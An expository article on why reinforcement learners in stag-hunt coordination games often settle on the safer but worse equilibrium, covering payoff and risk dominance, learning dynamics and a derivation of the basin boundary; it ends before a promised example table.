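# Why reinforcement learners settle on worse equilibria in coordination games: basins of attraction

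## Coordination games, equilibria and learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. When several agents learn at the same time, each one's reward depends on what the others do. The group can often settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, and sometimes one pattern is better for everybody. Yet agents that each improve their own reward often end up in a worse one. To explain this, researchers treat learning as motion through the space of possible behaviours and ask which starting points lead to which pattern. The set of all starting points that lead to a given pattern is its basin of attraction.

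The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of agents on three versions of the game. Hunting the stag together paid 2 each and taking the hare paid 1, while a hunter who went for the stag alone lost 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on the version. They ran each version 1,024 times from random starting points. Without the gifts of reward that the paper tests as a remedy, pairs ended up hunting the stag in 25.4% of runs at the mildest penalty, 8.6% at the middle one and none at the harshest. Agents of the same kind matched in every run of a simpler game, where matching on either action paid the same, so they had no general trouble coordinating.

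### The stag hunt and its equilibria

A game in the technical sense has players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but all of them are worth the same to a given player, so it hardly matters which one the players reach. The stag hunt is a general-sum game: one player's gain need not be another's loss, so some outcomes can be better for all. The running example is a stag hunt with these payoffs, Player 1's first in each cell:

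| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who always takes the same action follows a pure strategy. A player who randomises, say by hunting the stag seven times in ten, follows a mixed strategy. The value of a mixed strategy is its average payoff over the possible outcomes. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the other player's strategy. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others', the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player gains by changing only their own.

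Stag and Stag is one such equilibrium, because each hunter gets 4 and would get only 3 by switching alone. Hare and Hare is another, because each gets 2 and would get 0 by switching alone. The mismatched outcomes are not equilibria, since the lone stag hunter gets 0 and would get 2 by switching to hare. The stag hunt is a coordination game, meaning a game with several equilibria that the players reach by matching their choices. It differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round because each player earns more by defecting.

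The game also has a third, mixed equilibrium. Suppose the partner plays Stag with probability *y*. The two actions then earn, on average:

- Stag: 4*y*
- Hare: 3*y* + 2(1 − *y*) = 2 + *y*

The two expected payoffs are equal when *y* = 2/3. Against such a partner, both actions earn 8/3, about 2.67, so every strategy is a best response. If both players play Stag with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing, so this is a mixed equilibrium. Stag earns more when *y* is above 2/3 and Hare earns more when it is below, so 2/3 is the game's threshold probability. Learners do not stay at the mixed equilibrium, even though it gives them more than they earn when both play Hare.

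### Two ways to learn

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions, usually with some randomness. In most tasks it has to cover every situation the agent can face. A single round of the stag hunt has one situation and two actions, so a policy is just one number, the probability of Stag. If *x* is this probability for the first agent and *y* for the second, each pair of policies is a point in a square whose corners are the four pure outcomes.

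Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, separated learners that ignore other agents, or are unaware of them, from learners that try to estimate their partners' strategies and the value of joint actions. A learner of the first kind, called an independent learner, improves its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment, so it can use any method built for a single agent. But the other agents are learning too, so an action that earned 0 early in training may earn 4 later because the partner's behavior has changed.

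One large family of methods, policy gradient, shifts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. In the running example the first agent's expected reward is

V(*x*, *y*) = *x* · 4*y* + (1 − *x*)(2 + *y*)

and its slope in *x* is 4*y* − (2 + *y*) = 3*y* − 2. That is simply the advantage of Stag over Hare, given the partner. If both agents are at 0.7, the slope is 3 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, each agent moves from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.71.

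An agent in training does not know the payoff table, so it has to estimate the slope from the rounds it plays. A common estimator, Reinforce, multiplies the reward from a round by the slope of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) analyses this estimator among others. When both agents play Stag with probability 0.7, a round in which both choose Stag gives the first agent an estimate of 4/0.7 ≈ +5.7. If it plays Hare while its partner plays Stag, the estimate is −3/0.3 = −10. If both play Hare, the estimate is about −6.7, and if it plays Stag alone, the estimate is 0. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these estimates average 0.1, which is the true slope. It favours Stag, but it is very small compared with the noise in a single round's estimate.

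Q-learning works differently. The agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action and mostly picks the action with the highest one, while now and then trying the other to keep its estimate current. After each round it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

In tasks with many steps, this formula adds a discounted estimate of later rewards to the immediate reward. Suppose an agent's estimates are 2.8 for Stag and 2.7 for Hare, which are the true averages against a partner who plays Stag seven times in ten. The agent picks Stag, but the partner plays Hare. The reward is 0, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for Stag falls to 2.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 2.8) = 2.52. The agent then switches to Hare because its estimate is now higher, although Stag still earns more on average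 against this partner. Wang and colleagues used Q-learners whose estimates came from a neural network.

After the switch, the partner encounters Hare more often and Stag less often. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe the resulting spiral, in which slight doubt about the partner leads an agent to choose Hare, the partner becomes less likely to hunt the stag, and the pair drifts to the worse equilibrium. How much doubt is needed depends on the payoffs. In the running example, an agent switches to Hare if the chance that the partner won't hunt the stag is more than one in three. In the harshest version that Wang and colleagues used, more than one in twelve is enough.

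### Where the learning ends

The same feedback can also carry a pair upwards. Let two policy-gradient agents repeat the update above, with exact slopes and a step size of 0.1, and stop any probability that would pass 0 or 1 at the edge. If they start level they stay level, so one number describes both:

| Updates so far | Both start at 0.7 | Both start at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
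| 1 | 0.710 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 0.520 |
| 6 | 0.828 | 0.345 |
| 9 | 1 (Stag) | 0 (Hare) |

The slope 3*y* − 2 is three times the distance of *y* from 2/3, so each update increases the agents' distance from 2/3 by 30%, whichever side they are on. The game, the payoffs and the learning rule are the same in both columns. Agents that start by choosing at random, at 0.5 each, are well inside the range that leads to Hare, because against a random partner Stag earns 2 on average and Hare earns 2.5.

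A fixed point of a learning process is a point that updates leave unchanged. This rule has three fixed points, which are the game's three equilibria. A fixed point is stable if agents that start near it stay near it and return to it. The equilibria (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are stable, but the mixed equilibrium is unstable. A pair that starts at exactly 2/3 stays there, while a pair that starts slightly above it, at 0.667, moves away and reaches (Stag, Stag) after 27 updates.

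Some disturbances shrink. If one agent is slightly above 2/3 and the other is below it by the same amount, the updates draw both back to 2/3. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle, a point that attracts from some directions and repels in others. The saddle and the paths that converge to it form the basin boundary, the curve that separates the starting points that end at Stag from those that end at Hare. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) proves this for two-action coordination games under the replicator dynamics, an equation in which an action's probability grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. Two agents that both start above 2/3 are on the Stag side, and two that both start below are on the Hare side. When they start on opposite sides of 2/3, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule,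 as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out.

### Convergence and selection

Much of the theory of learning in games concerns whether learning settles on an equilibrium, rather than which one it settles on. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, first presented in 2000, studied the gradient rule used above with very small steps, for any game with two players and two actions. They proved that if the players' strategies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Learning stops only where neither player can gain from a small change in strategy, and because each player's expected payoff is a straight-line function of their own probability, no large change would help either. When the strategies never converge, as can happen in some games, the players' average payoffs still approach those of some equilibrium. In games with the structure of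 the stag hunt, Singh and colleagues showed that the strategies converge to a corner of the square. Their theorem does not determine which corner, although in the running example one of the two candidates has twice the payoff of the other.

Giannou and colleagues studied stochastic games, a far wider class in which the players' actions also change the game's state. They call an equilibrium stable if, at every point close to it, the players' gradients taken together point back towards it. A policy-gradient process that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium and takes small enough steps converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even when its gradient estimates are as noisy as those of Reinforce.

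Both pure equilibria of the running example meet this condition, so the theorem applies to Hare as much as to Stag. Near Stag and Stag, the slopes are close to +1 and push both probabilities up; near Hare and Hare, they are close to −2 and push both down. The mixed equilibrium does not meet the condition. If *x* and *y* differ from 2/3 by *a* and *b*, the quantity that must be negative is 6*ab*, which is positive whenever both probabilities are on the same side of 2/3.

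Giannou and colleagues acknowledge that when a game has several equilibria, the best one can hope for is a local guarantee, conditional on starting in the right basin. Even then, an unlucky run of estimates can push the agents out of the basin, possibly permanently. The theorem shows that a suitable neighbourhood exists around each stable equilibrium, but not how much of the space it covers.

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, start by separating whether learners converge from which equilibrium they reach. They ran ordinary policy gradient in a stag hunt from a 21 by 21 grid of starting points, and it reached Stag from 27.0% of them. In *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026), where each hunter chooses a degree of commitment to the stag, plain gradient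 learning reached Stag from 36 of 81 starting points and Hare from the other 45. The two shares are not comparable because the experiments used different formulations of the game and different grids. The second experiment used exact updates without noise, and all 81 runs converged to an equilibrium, so a test of convergence alone would count the 45 runs that reached Hare as successes too.

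## Better equilibria and safer equilibria

Calling a run that ends at Hare a failure requires a standard by which Stag is better. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to select a single equilibrium for every game and ranked equilibria in two ways. Payoff dominance compares what the players earn at each equilibrium. Risk dominance compares how safe each equilibrium's strategies are for players who are unsure what the others will do. In the running example, the two criteria rank Stag and Hare in opposite orders.

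### Payoffs, welfare and risk

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives no player less, and at least one player more, than any other equilibrium. (Stag, Stag) is payoff-dominant because it pays each player 4, while (Hare, Hare) pays each player 2. Total welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, which is 8 at (Stag, Stag) and 4 at (Hare, Hare). Wang and colleagues call the equilibrium with the largest sum prosocial. A payoff-dominant equilibrium always has the largest sum, but an equilibrium with the largest sum is not always payoff-dominant. For example, an equilibrium that pays one player 5 and the other 1 has a larger sum than one that pays each player 2, but it is not payoff-dominant because the second player gets less.

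Risk dominance compares equilibria by their deviation losses. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the payoff that player gives up by switching actions while the other player does not. In the running example, each player's loss is 4 − 3 = 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 2 − 0 = 2 at (Hare, Hare). In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for Stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for Hare, so Hare is risk-dominant. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, works through the same payoffs.

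The losses measure safety because they fix the threshold probability. Write *a* for the payoff when both play Stag, *c* for Stag alone, *b* for Hare against Stag and *d* for both Hare. Against a partner who plays Stag with probability *p*, the two actions earn the same when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*

which rearranges to *p*(*a* − *b*) = (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*). The left side is the gain from having chosen Stag when the partner does too, weighted by how likely that is, and the right side is the weighted cost of having chosen Stag when the partner does not. Solving for *p* gives

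p* = (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)) = 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3

The threshold is the deviation loss at Hare divided by the sum of the two deviation losses, so it is above 1/2 exactly when the loss at Hare is larger. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is therefore the one that earns more against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. If the players' payoffs differ, each has their own threshold, and Hare is risk-dominant when the two thresholds add up to more than 1.

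In the square of possible policies, Stag is the best reply for both agents where both play Stag with probability above 2/3, which covers 1/9 of the area. Hare is the best reply for both where both probabilities are below 2/3, which covers 4/9. This 4 to 1 ratio equals the ratio of the two products in the product test. The test uses only payoffs, while a basin of attraction also depends on how the agents learn, so the risk-dominant equilibrium should not be defined as the one with the larger basin, as some authors describe it.

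Hofbauer's *Equilibrium Selection* describes a process that can select a different equilibrium from the product test. It adds random mutation to the replicator dynamics, starts with so much mutation that all actions are equally common, and lowers the mutation to zero. In coordination games where a mismatch gives zero payoff, the process leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the deviation losses. In symmetric games, the product test selects the same equilibrium. But if the losses are 9 and 9 at one equilibrium and 1 and 36 at the other, the product test selects the first, with products of 81 and 36, while Hofbauer's process selects the second, with sums of square roots of 6 and 7.

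### Which equilibrium should reasoning players choose?

Harsanyi and Selten let payoff dominance override risk dominance, so their theory selects Stag in the running example. Van Damme finds their reasons unconvincing and cites a counterargument by the game theorist Robert Aumann, who argued that if the hunters talk beforehand, a promise to choose Stag carries no information. A hunter who intends to take a hare earns 3 if the partner goes for the stag and only 2 otherwise, so this hunter also wants the partner to choose Stag and will make the same promise as a hunter who intends to keep it. Harsanyi and Selten accepted the point and concluded that players can't be expected to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless payoff dominance is already part of what one means by rationality. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) later estimated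 how likely each equilibrium is from the strength of each player's incentives.

Slight doubt about the payoffs also favours the safer equilibrium. Van Damme describes a model, developed with Hans Carlsson, in which Hare yields *x* when both players choose it and *x* + 1 against Stag, while Stag still yields 4 or 0. Each player observes *x* with a small independent error. Stag is the better choice whatever the partner does if *x* is below 0, and Hare is if *x* is above 3. A player who observes a value just under 3 knows that the partner may have seen one above 3 and would then play Hare, which makes Hare the better choice there too. The same reasoning extends to successively lower values, and the matching reasoning for Stag extends upwards from 0. They meet at 1.5, where both actions earn an average of 2 against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. In the running example *x* is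 2, so both players choose Hare, even though each knows the payoffs almost exactly and knows that they would earn twice as much if both chose Stag.

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) extends the threshold idea to games with many actions. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is best whenever that player gives at least probability *p* to the others playing theirs. In the running example, Stag is 2/3-dominant and Hare is 1/3-dominant. When players lack common knowledge of the game, an equilibrium is the only one selected if its *p* is low enough, and how low depends on what the players know about each other.

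### Why selfish learners do not respond to social value

For independent learners, the case against payoff dominance is simpler. In the notation above, with a partner who plays Stag with probability *y*, the slope that a policy-gradient agent follows is

*y*(*a* − *b*) − (1 − *y*)(*d* − *c*)

The payoffs enter only as differences between the agent's own two actions, with the partner's action held fixed.

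Suppose we add 100 to both of the agent's payoffs against a partner who plays Stag, and do the same for the partner. Hunting the stag together now gives each player 104, and taking a hare against Stag gives 103. The differences *a* − *b* = 1 and *d* − *c* = 2 are unchanged, so the slope is still 3*y* − 2 and the threshold is still 2/3. Total welfare at (Stag, Stag) has risen from 8 to 208, while at (Hare, Hare) it is still 4. The same argument works for any number in place of 100, so the social value of Stag can grow without limit while the slope and threshold stay the same.

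The bonus has no effect because an agent collects it whenever its partner plays Stag, regardless of its own action. If the extra 100 went only to hunters who catch the stag together, *a* would be 104, *b* would still be 3, and the threshold would fall to 2/103, or about 0.02. So selfish learners respond to a large reward only to the extent that their own action changes it.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) uses a family of games built this way to prove that exploration can reduce agents' reward by an arbitrarily large factor. The payoff is 2*M* for hunting together and 2*M* − 1 for playing Hare against Stag, while the other two payoffs stay at 0 and 2. Setting *M* = 2 gives the running example.

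| *M* | Both Stag, each | Hare against Stag | Total at Stag | Total at Hare | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 40 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,999 | 4,000 | 4 | 2/3 |

If *M* = 1,000 and both agents start with a 0.6 probability of Stag, each initially earns about 1,200 a round. The slope is −0.2, as in the running example, so with exact updates they too reach Hare after nine steps and earn 2 each. At the start, an agent that raised its probability of Stag by 0.01 would lose 0.002 and its partner would gain about 20, but independent learning takes account only of the agent's own loss.

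Leonardos and Piliouras also give a twin family in which hunting the stag alone has a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0. The deviation loss at Hare is then 0.5 and the threshold is 1/3 for every *M*, so Stag is the safer choice. In the original family, no increase in *M* can make Stag safer than Hare. Their proof treats the square where both agents exceed the threshold as the whole Stag basin. The square is only part of the basin, since some pairs on opposite sides of the threshold also reach Stag, but that part is enough for the proof.

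The argument is not special to the stag hunt. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) splits any finite game into three components, one of which it calls nonstrategic. In this component, as *Decomposition of games* (2019) puts it in plain terms, a player's payoff depends on the other players' strategies and never on the player's own. Removing it leaves the set of equilibria unchanged but can change how much the equilibria are worth. In the running example, one finds it by averaging a hunter's two payoffs against each action of the partner:

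| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstrategic part | 3.5 | 1 |
| What remains if the hunter plays Stag | +0.5 | −1 |
| What remains if the hunter plays Hare | −0.5 | +1 |

In the game that remains, each player gets 0.5 at (Stag, Stag) and 1 at (Hare, Hare), so all of Stag's advantage in welfare comes from the nonstrategic part. The slopes and the threshold are the same as before, so a selfish policy-gradient agent learns in the stag hunt exactly as it would in a game where Hare is both the better and the safer equilibrium.

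Harsanyi and Selten deliberately gave risk dominance the same property. One of the axioms they derive it from requires two games with the same best replies to have the same risk-dominant equilibrium. Payoff dominance violates that axiom. If players get the bonus of 100 when their partner plays Hare instead of Stag, the best replies don't change, but (Hare, Hare) becomes the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

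For agents that learn from samples, the argument holds only on average. When two Reinforce agents each choose Stag with probability 0.7, the bonus of 100 changes the estimate from a round in which both choose Stag from +5.7 to about +149, and the estimate from a round of Hare against Stag from −10 to about −343. The average is still 0.1. Similarly, for a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1, one failed hunt now lowers the estimate for Stag by about 7 points instead of 0.28, although the true gap between the actions is still 0.1. This added noise can carry a pair across the basin boundary in either direction, and agents trained to avoid variable rewards would respond to it directly. None of this gives learners a reason to prefer the outcome with the higher total.

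### When "better" is less clear

The running example is an easy case for calling one equilibrium socially desirable, because both hunters get a higher payoff in the stag equilibrium and nobody else is affected.

In the game that Wang and colleagues call Assurance, the better equilibrium is also the safer one. Matching on one action pays 2 each, matching on the other pays 1 each, and a mismatch pays nothing. The products of deviation losses are 4 and 1, and the threshold for the better action is 1/3. Without gifts, their Q-learners reached the better equilibrium in only 56.8% of runs, although Wang and colleagues say one would expect the game to be easy. The better equilibrium has the larger basin, but learners probably miss it when both agents' initial estimates happen to favour the worse action, which starts them well inside the other basin. People can miss such an equilibrium too. In the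 coordination game of *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, only half of the subjects chose the strategy that belonged to the payoff- and risk-dominant equilibrium. Coordination on the better outcome can therefore fail even without a conflict between "better" and "safer", although such a conflict makes it harder. Zizzo (2004), in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, shows that changing the payoffs to make the players' interests harmonious enough removes the conflict.

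Bach or Stravinsky is a game about two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In Wang and colleagues' version, going together to one concert gives them payoffs of 2 and 1, going together to the other gives 1 and 2, and going separately gives both 0. Neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other, and both have a total payoff of 3 and a product of losses of 2. Wang and colleagues count either one as prosocial, so their agents' 100% success rate in this game measures only whether they chose the same concert.

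Leonardos and Piliouras use a lopsided version in which one concert gives the players 1.5 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 2. The second player's choice has higher total welfare, 3 against 2.5, and is also risk-dominant, by 2 to 1.5. But they point out that a first player who knows nothing about the partner still does better with their own favourite, which earns 0.75 on average against 0.5. Welfare also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying the second player's payoffs by 0.4 leaves both players' best replies and the risk-dominant equilibrium unchanged, but total welfare becomes 1.9 for the first player's choice and 1.8 for the second's. Adding rewards makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both agents. Payoff dominance avoids this assumption, but it can't rank the equilibria when the players disagree about which is better.

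Mistakes raise a different difficulty, because both rankings of the pure equilibria rest on the assumption that agents do what they intend. Suppose that each hunter who intends to hunt the stag takes a hare instead with probability 0.4. In the running example, two hunters who both intend Stag then earn 2.48 each on average, which is more than the 2 they would each earn if both chose Hare. But either could earn 2.6 on average by always taking the hare while the other still intends Stag, so both intending Stag is no longer an equilibrium and the game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

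In the harshest of Wang and colleagues' games, where a lone stag hunter loses 10, mistakes can make Hare the better equilibrium. With an error rate of 0.1, two hunters who intend Stag earn 0.82 each, less than the 1 each they would earn from Hare. If the errors cannot be trained away, a pair that settles on Hare has reached the better outcome for both.

Finally, whether an equilibrium is payoff-dominant depends on which players are compared. In a three-player example from Van Damme, player 3 can either end the game at once, which gives everyone 1, or let players 1 and 2 choose between two actions. If they match on one action, all three players get 2. If they match on the other, players 1 and 2 get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If they don't match, nobody gets anything. For players 1 and 2, the outcome that gives them 3 is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, so a pair of selfish learners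 would tend towards it. Total welfare does not reflect the harm to player 3, because the three payoffs add up to 6 either way. And if player 3 expects the other two to choose that outcome, player 3 ends the game and everyone gets 1. The problem is sharper when sellers' pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high, because the buyers who pay those prices are not players in the game.

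## From a learning rule to the boundary between outcomes

In the running example, Stag has the higher payoff, Hare is safer, and a pair of learners can end at either, depending on where they start. For one simple learning process, an exact formula gives the curve that separates the starting points that lead to Stag from those that lead to Hare. To derive it, we replace a long series of small random updates with a differential equation, then find a quantity that the equation leaves unchanged.

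### Small steps become an equation

Cross learning is one of the most basic reinforcement rules. An agent stores only the probability of each action. After a round it raises the probability of the action it has just taken, by an amount proportional to the reward, and lowers the other to match. If *x* is the agent's probability of Stag, *u* the reward and *α* the step size, then

- after playing Stag, *x* rises by *αu*(1 − *x*)
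- after playing Hare, *x* falls by *αux*

The rule needs rewards between 0 and 1, so we divide the payoffs of the running example by 4. Suppose both agents play Stag with probability 0.7 and the step size is 0.01. A round can then go four ways for the first agent:

| Outcome | Chance | Scaled reward | Change in *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Stag | 0.49 | 1 | +0.00300 |
| Stag alone | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
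| Hare against Stag | 0.21 | 0.75 | −0.00525 |
| Both play Hare | 0.09 | 0.5 | −0.00350 |

These changes, weighted by their probabilities, average +0.0000525. A successful joint hunt moves the agent almost sixty times as far in one round, so chance dominates in the short run.

The same calculation works for any pair of probabilities. The agent plays Stag with probability *x* and then earns *y* on average, in scaled units. It plays Hare with probability 1 − *x* and then earns (2 + *y*)/4. The average change in *x* is therefore

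*α*[*x*(1 − *x*)*y* − (1 − *x*)*x*(2 + *y*)/4] = *αx*(1 − *x*)(3*y* − 2)/4

Now let one unit of time stand for 4/*α* rounds, and write *x*′ and *y*′ for the rates at which the two probabilities change per unit of time. If the steps are small enough for the average to take over, then

*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(3*y* − 2)

*y*′ = *y*(1 − *y*)(3*x* − 2)

These are the replicator dynamics of the stag hunt. The factor 3*y* − 2 is the advantage of Stag over Hare, as in the gradient rule. The new factor, *x*(1 − *x*), is largest when the agent picks both actions equally often and shrinks to zero as the agent settles on one action, because an agent that almost never tries an action has almost no chance to reinforce it. Both rules move each probability in the same direction but at different speeds, and this difference in speed gives them different basin boundaries.

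Multiplicative weights, a rule that multiplies each action's weight by a factor depending on its payoff, has the same limiting equation as Cross learning, as Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*.

### When the approximation holds

The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved the link between Cross learning and the replicator dynamics in 1997. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) states the result in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the random learning process converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time as the step size goes to zero, with time rescaled to match.

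This is because drift and noise add up differently. For the pair at 0.7, we can treat both as roughly constant over one unit of time. With a step size of 0.01, that unit takes 400 rounds. The average changes add up to 0.021, but the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.067, so many pairs move the wrong way. With a step size of 0.0001, the same unit takes 40,000 rounds. The drift is still 0.021, but the random part shrinks to about 0.007 because positive and negative surprises have more chances to cancel. Over one unit of time, each hundredfold cut in the step size reduces the noise tenfold and leaves the drift unchanged.

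The theorem covers only a time span fixed in advance, which limits what it implies about basins. A pair that starts very close to the boundary can stay near the mixed equilibrium long enough for small errors to carry it across. The equation is therefore least reliable in a strip around the boundary, and this strip narrows as the steps get smaller.

One can also keep the steps large and remove the noise by averaging. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) reports that physicists who study learning usually assume that agents interact infinitely many times before each change of behaviour, and it extends this method to Q-learning and other algorithms in tasks with several states. A third approach is to shrink the steps during training, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. *Penalty-regulated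 dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) explains that under such conditions the process can settle only where the averaged equation is at rest, which again leaves open which resting point it reaches. Benaïm and Weibull (2003) studied the corresponding approximation for large populations in which individuals adapt at random, and distinguished three precise senses in which it can be good.

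Averaging removes noise, but a learning rule that takes large steps can still depart from the replicator dynamics. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three discrete-time models whose limit is the replicator dynamics and found that they can behave very differently even in simple symmetric two-player, two-action games. Piliouras and colleagues give an example from traffic, in which a large population divides between two identical roads whose delay equals their load. With small steps, multiplicative weights settles on an equal split. Once the effective step size, which grows with the population, exceeds 4, the traffic alternates forever between two unequal splits. For coordination games, *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* gives explicit limits on the step size under which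 its guarantees for the continuous equation carry over to a discrete-time rule of this kind.

### The fixed points and the saddle

A pair is at rest when *x*′ and *y*′ are both zero. The first is zero if *x* is 0 or 1, or if *y* is 2/3. The second is zero if *y* is 0 or 1, or if *x* is 2/3. Only the four corners of the square and the mixed equilibrium satisfy both conditions.

To find out what happens near (2/3, 2/3), write *x* = 2/3 + *a* and *y* = 2/3 + *b*, with *a* and *b* small. Then 3*y* − 2 = 3*b*, and *x*(1 − *x*) is close to 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so

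*a*′ ≈ (2/3)*b* and *b*′ ≈ (2/3)*a*

Adding the two equations gives (*a* + *b*)′ ≈ (2/3)(*a* + *b*), and subtracting them gives (*a* − *b*)′ ≈ −(2/3)(*a* − *b*). So the part of the displacement that the agents share grows exponentially at rate 2/3, and the part in which they differ shrinks at the same rate. The rates +2/3 and −2/3 are the eigenvalues of the fixed point, and their opposite signs make it a saddle. If both agents start 0.01 above 2/3, their distance from 2/3 doubles about once per unit of time, but if one starts 0.01 above and the other 0.01 below, that distance halves about as often.

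The same calculation at the corners gives:

| Fixed point | Eigenvalues | Behaviour nearby |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), both Stag | −1 and −1 | attracts |
| (0, 0), both Hare | −2 and −2 | attracts |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), one of each | 1 and 2 | repels |
| (2/3, 2/3), mixed | 2/3 and −2/3 | saddle |

The convergence rate at each equilibrium equals the loss from deviating, which is 1 at Stag and 2 at Hare. A pair of learners near Hare therefore closes the remaining distance at twice the rate of a pair near Stag.

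The mismatched corners are fixed points of the replicator dynamics only because the dynamics cannot raise an action's probability from exactly zero. They are not equilibria, and the pair moves away from them if either player mixes.

### Deriving the boundary

Some starting points must lead to the saddle itself, and they form the boundary. To find them, divide one equation by the other, which removes time, and collect the terms in *x* on one side and the terms in *y* on the other:

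(3*x* − 2) / (*x*(1 − *x*)) d*x* = (3*y* − 2) / (*y*(1 − *y*)) d*y*

The fraction on the left equals 1/(1 − *x*) − 2/*x*, which is minus the slope of ln(*x*²(1 − *x*)). The right side has the same form in *y*. So along any path the logarithms of *x*²(1 − *x*) and *y*²(1 − *y*) always change by equal amounts, and the ratio

*x*²(1 − *x*) / (*y*²(1 − *y*))

keeps its starting value for ever.

*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) derives this from a more general law. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the stag hunt, the first agent's divergence from the mixed equilibrium minus the second agent's stays constant as both change during learning.

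At the saddle, *x* and *y* are equal and the ratio is 1. Any path that leads to the saddle must therefore have had a ratio of 1 all along, which means

*x*²(1 − *x*) − *y*²(1 − *y*) = 0

The difference on the left is not itself constant. On other paths it grows or shrinks, but it never changes sign, and a pair that starts at zero stays at zero. The expression factors:

(*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y* − *x*² − *xy* − *y*²) = 0

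The first factor gives the diagonal, *x* = *y*. Agents that start equal stay equal, and the diagonal carries them away from the saddle, up to Stag or down to Hare. The second factor gives the boundary:

*x* + *y* = *x*² + *xy* + *y*²

Solved for *y*, it is

*y* = ½(1 − *x* + √(1 + 2*x* − 3*x*²))

The curve is part of an ellipse. It runs from (0, 1) through (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 0). A starting point leads to Stag if *x*² + *xy* + *y*² is greater than *x* + *y*, and to Hare if it is smaller. For each starting probability of the first agent, the partner must start above the following value for the pair to reach Stag:

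| First agent | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner needs more than | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 2/3 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

If one agent starts with a 0.9 probability of hunting stag, both can thus learn to hunt stag even when its partner mostly hunts hares at first, provided the partner starts above 0.35. If the agent starts by choosing at random, its partner must start well above the threshold of 2/3.

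In Panageas and Piliouras's version of the game, *Stag* and *Hare* earn the same when the partner plays *Stag* with probability 2/3, so the mixed equilibrium is at (2/3, 2/3). The boundary given by the formula passes through this point. Their text mistakenly says that each agent chooses *Hare* with probability 2/3 at the mixed equilibrium. That would put the equilibrium at (1/3, 1/3), which is not on the boundary, since *y* ≈ 0.91 there when *x* = 1/3. Their proof uses the correct value, so the slip does not affect their result.

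### One run on each side

The first agent starts at 0.5 in two separate runs. Its partner starts at 0.85 in one and 0.75 in the other, on either side of the boundary value of 0.81. The conserved ratio determines both paths exactly. The rows below show points along each path and are not equally spaced in time.

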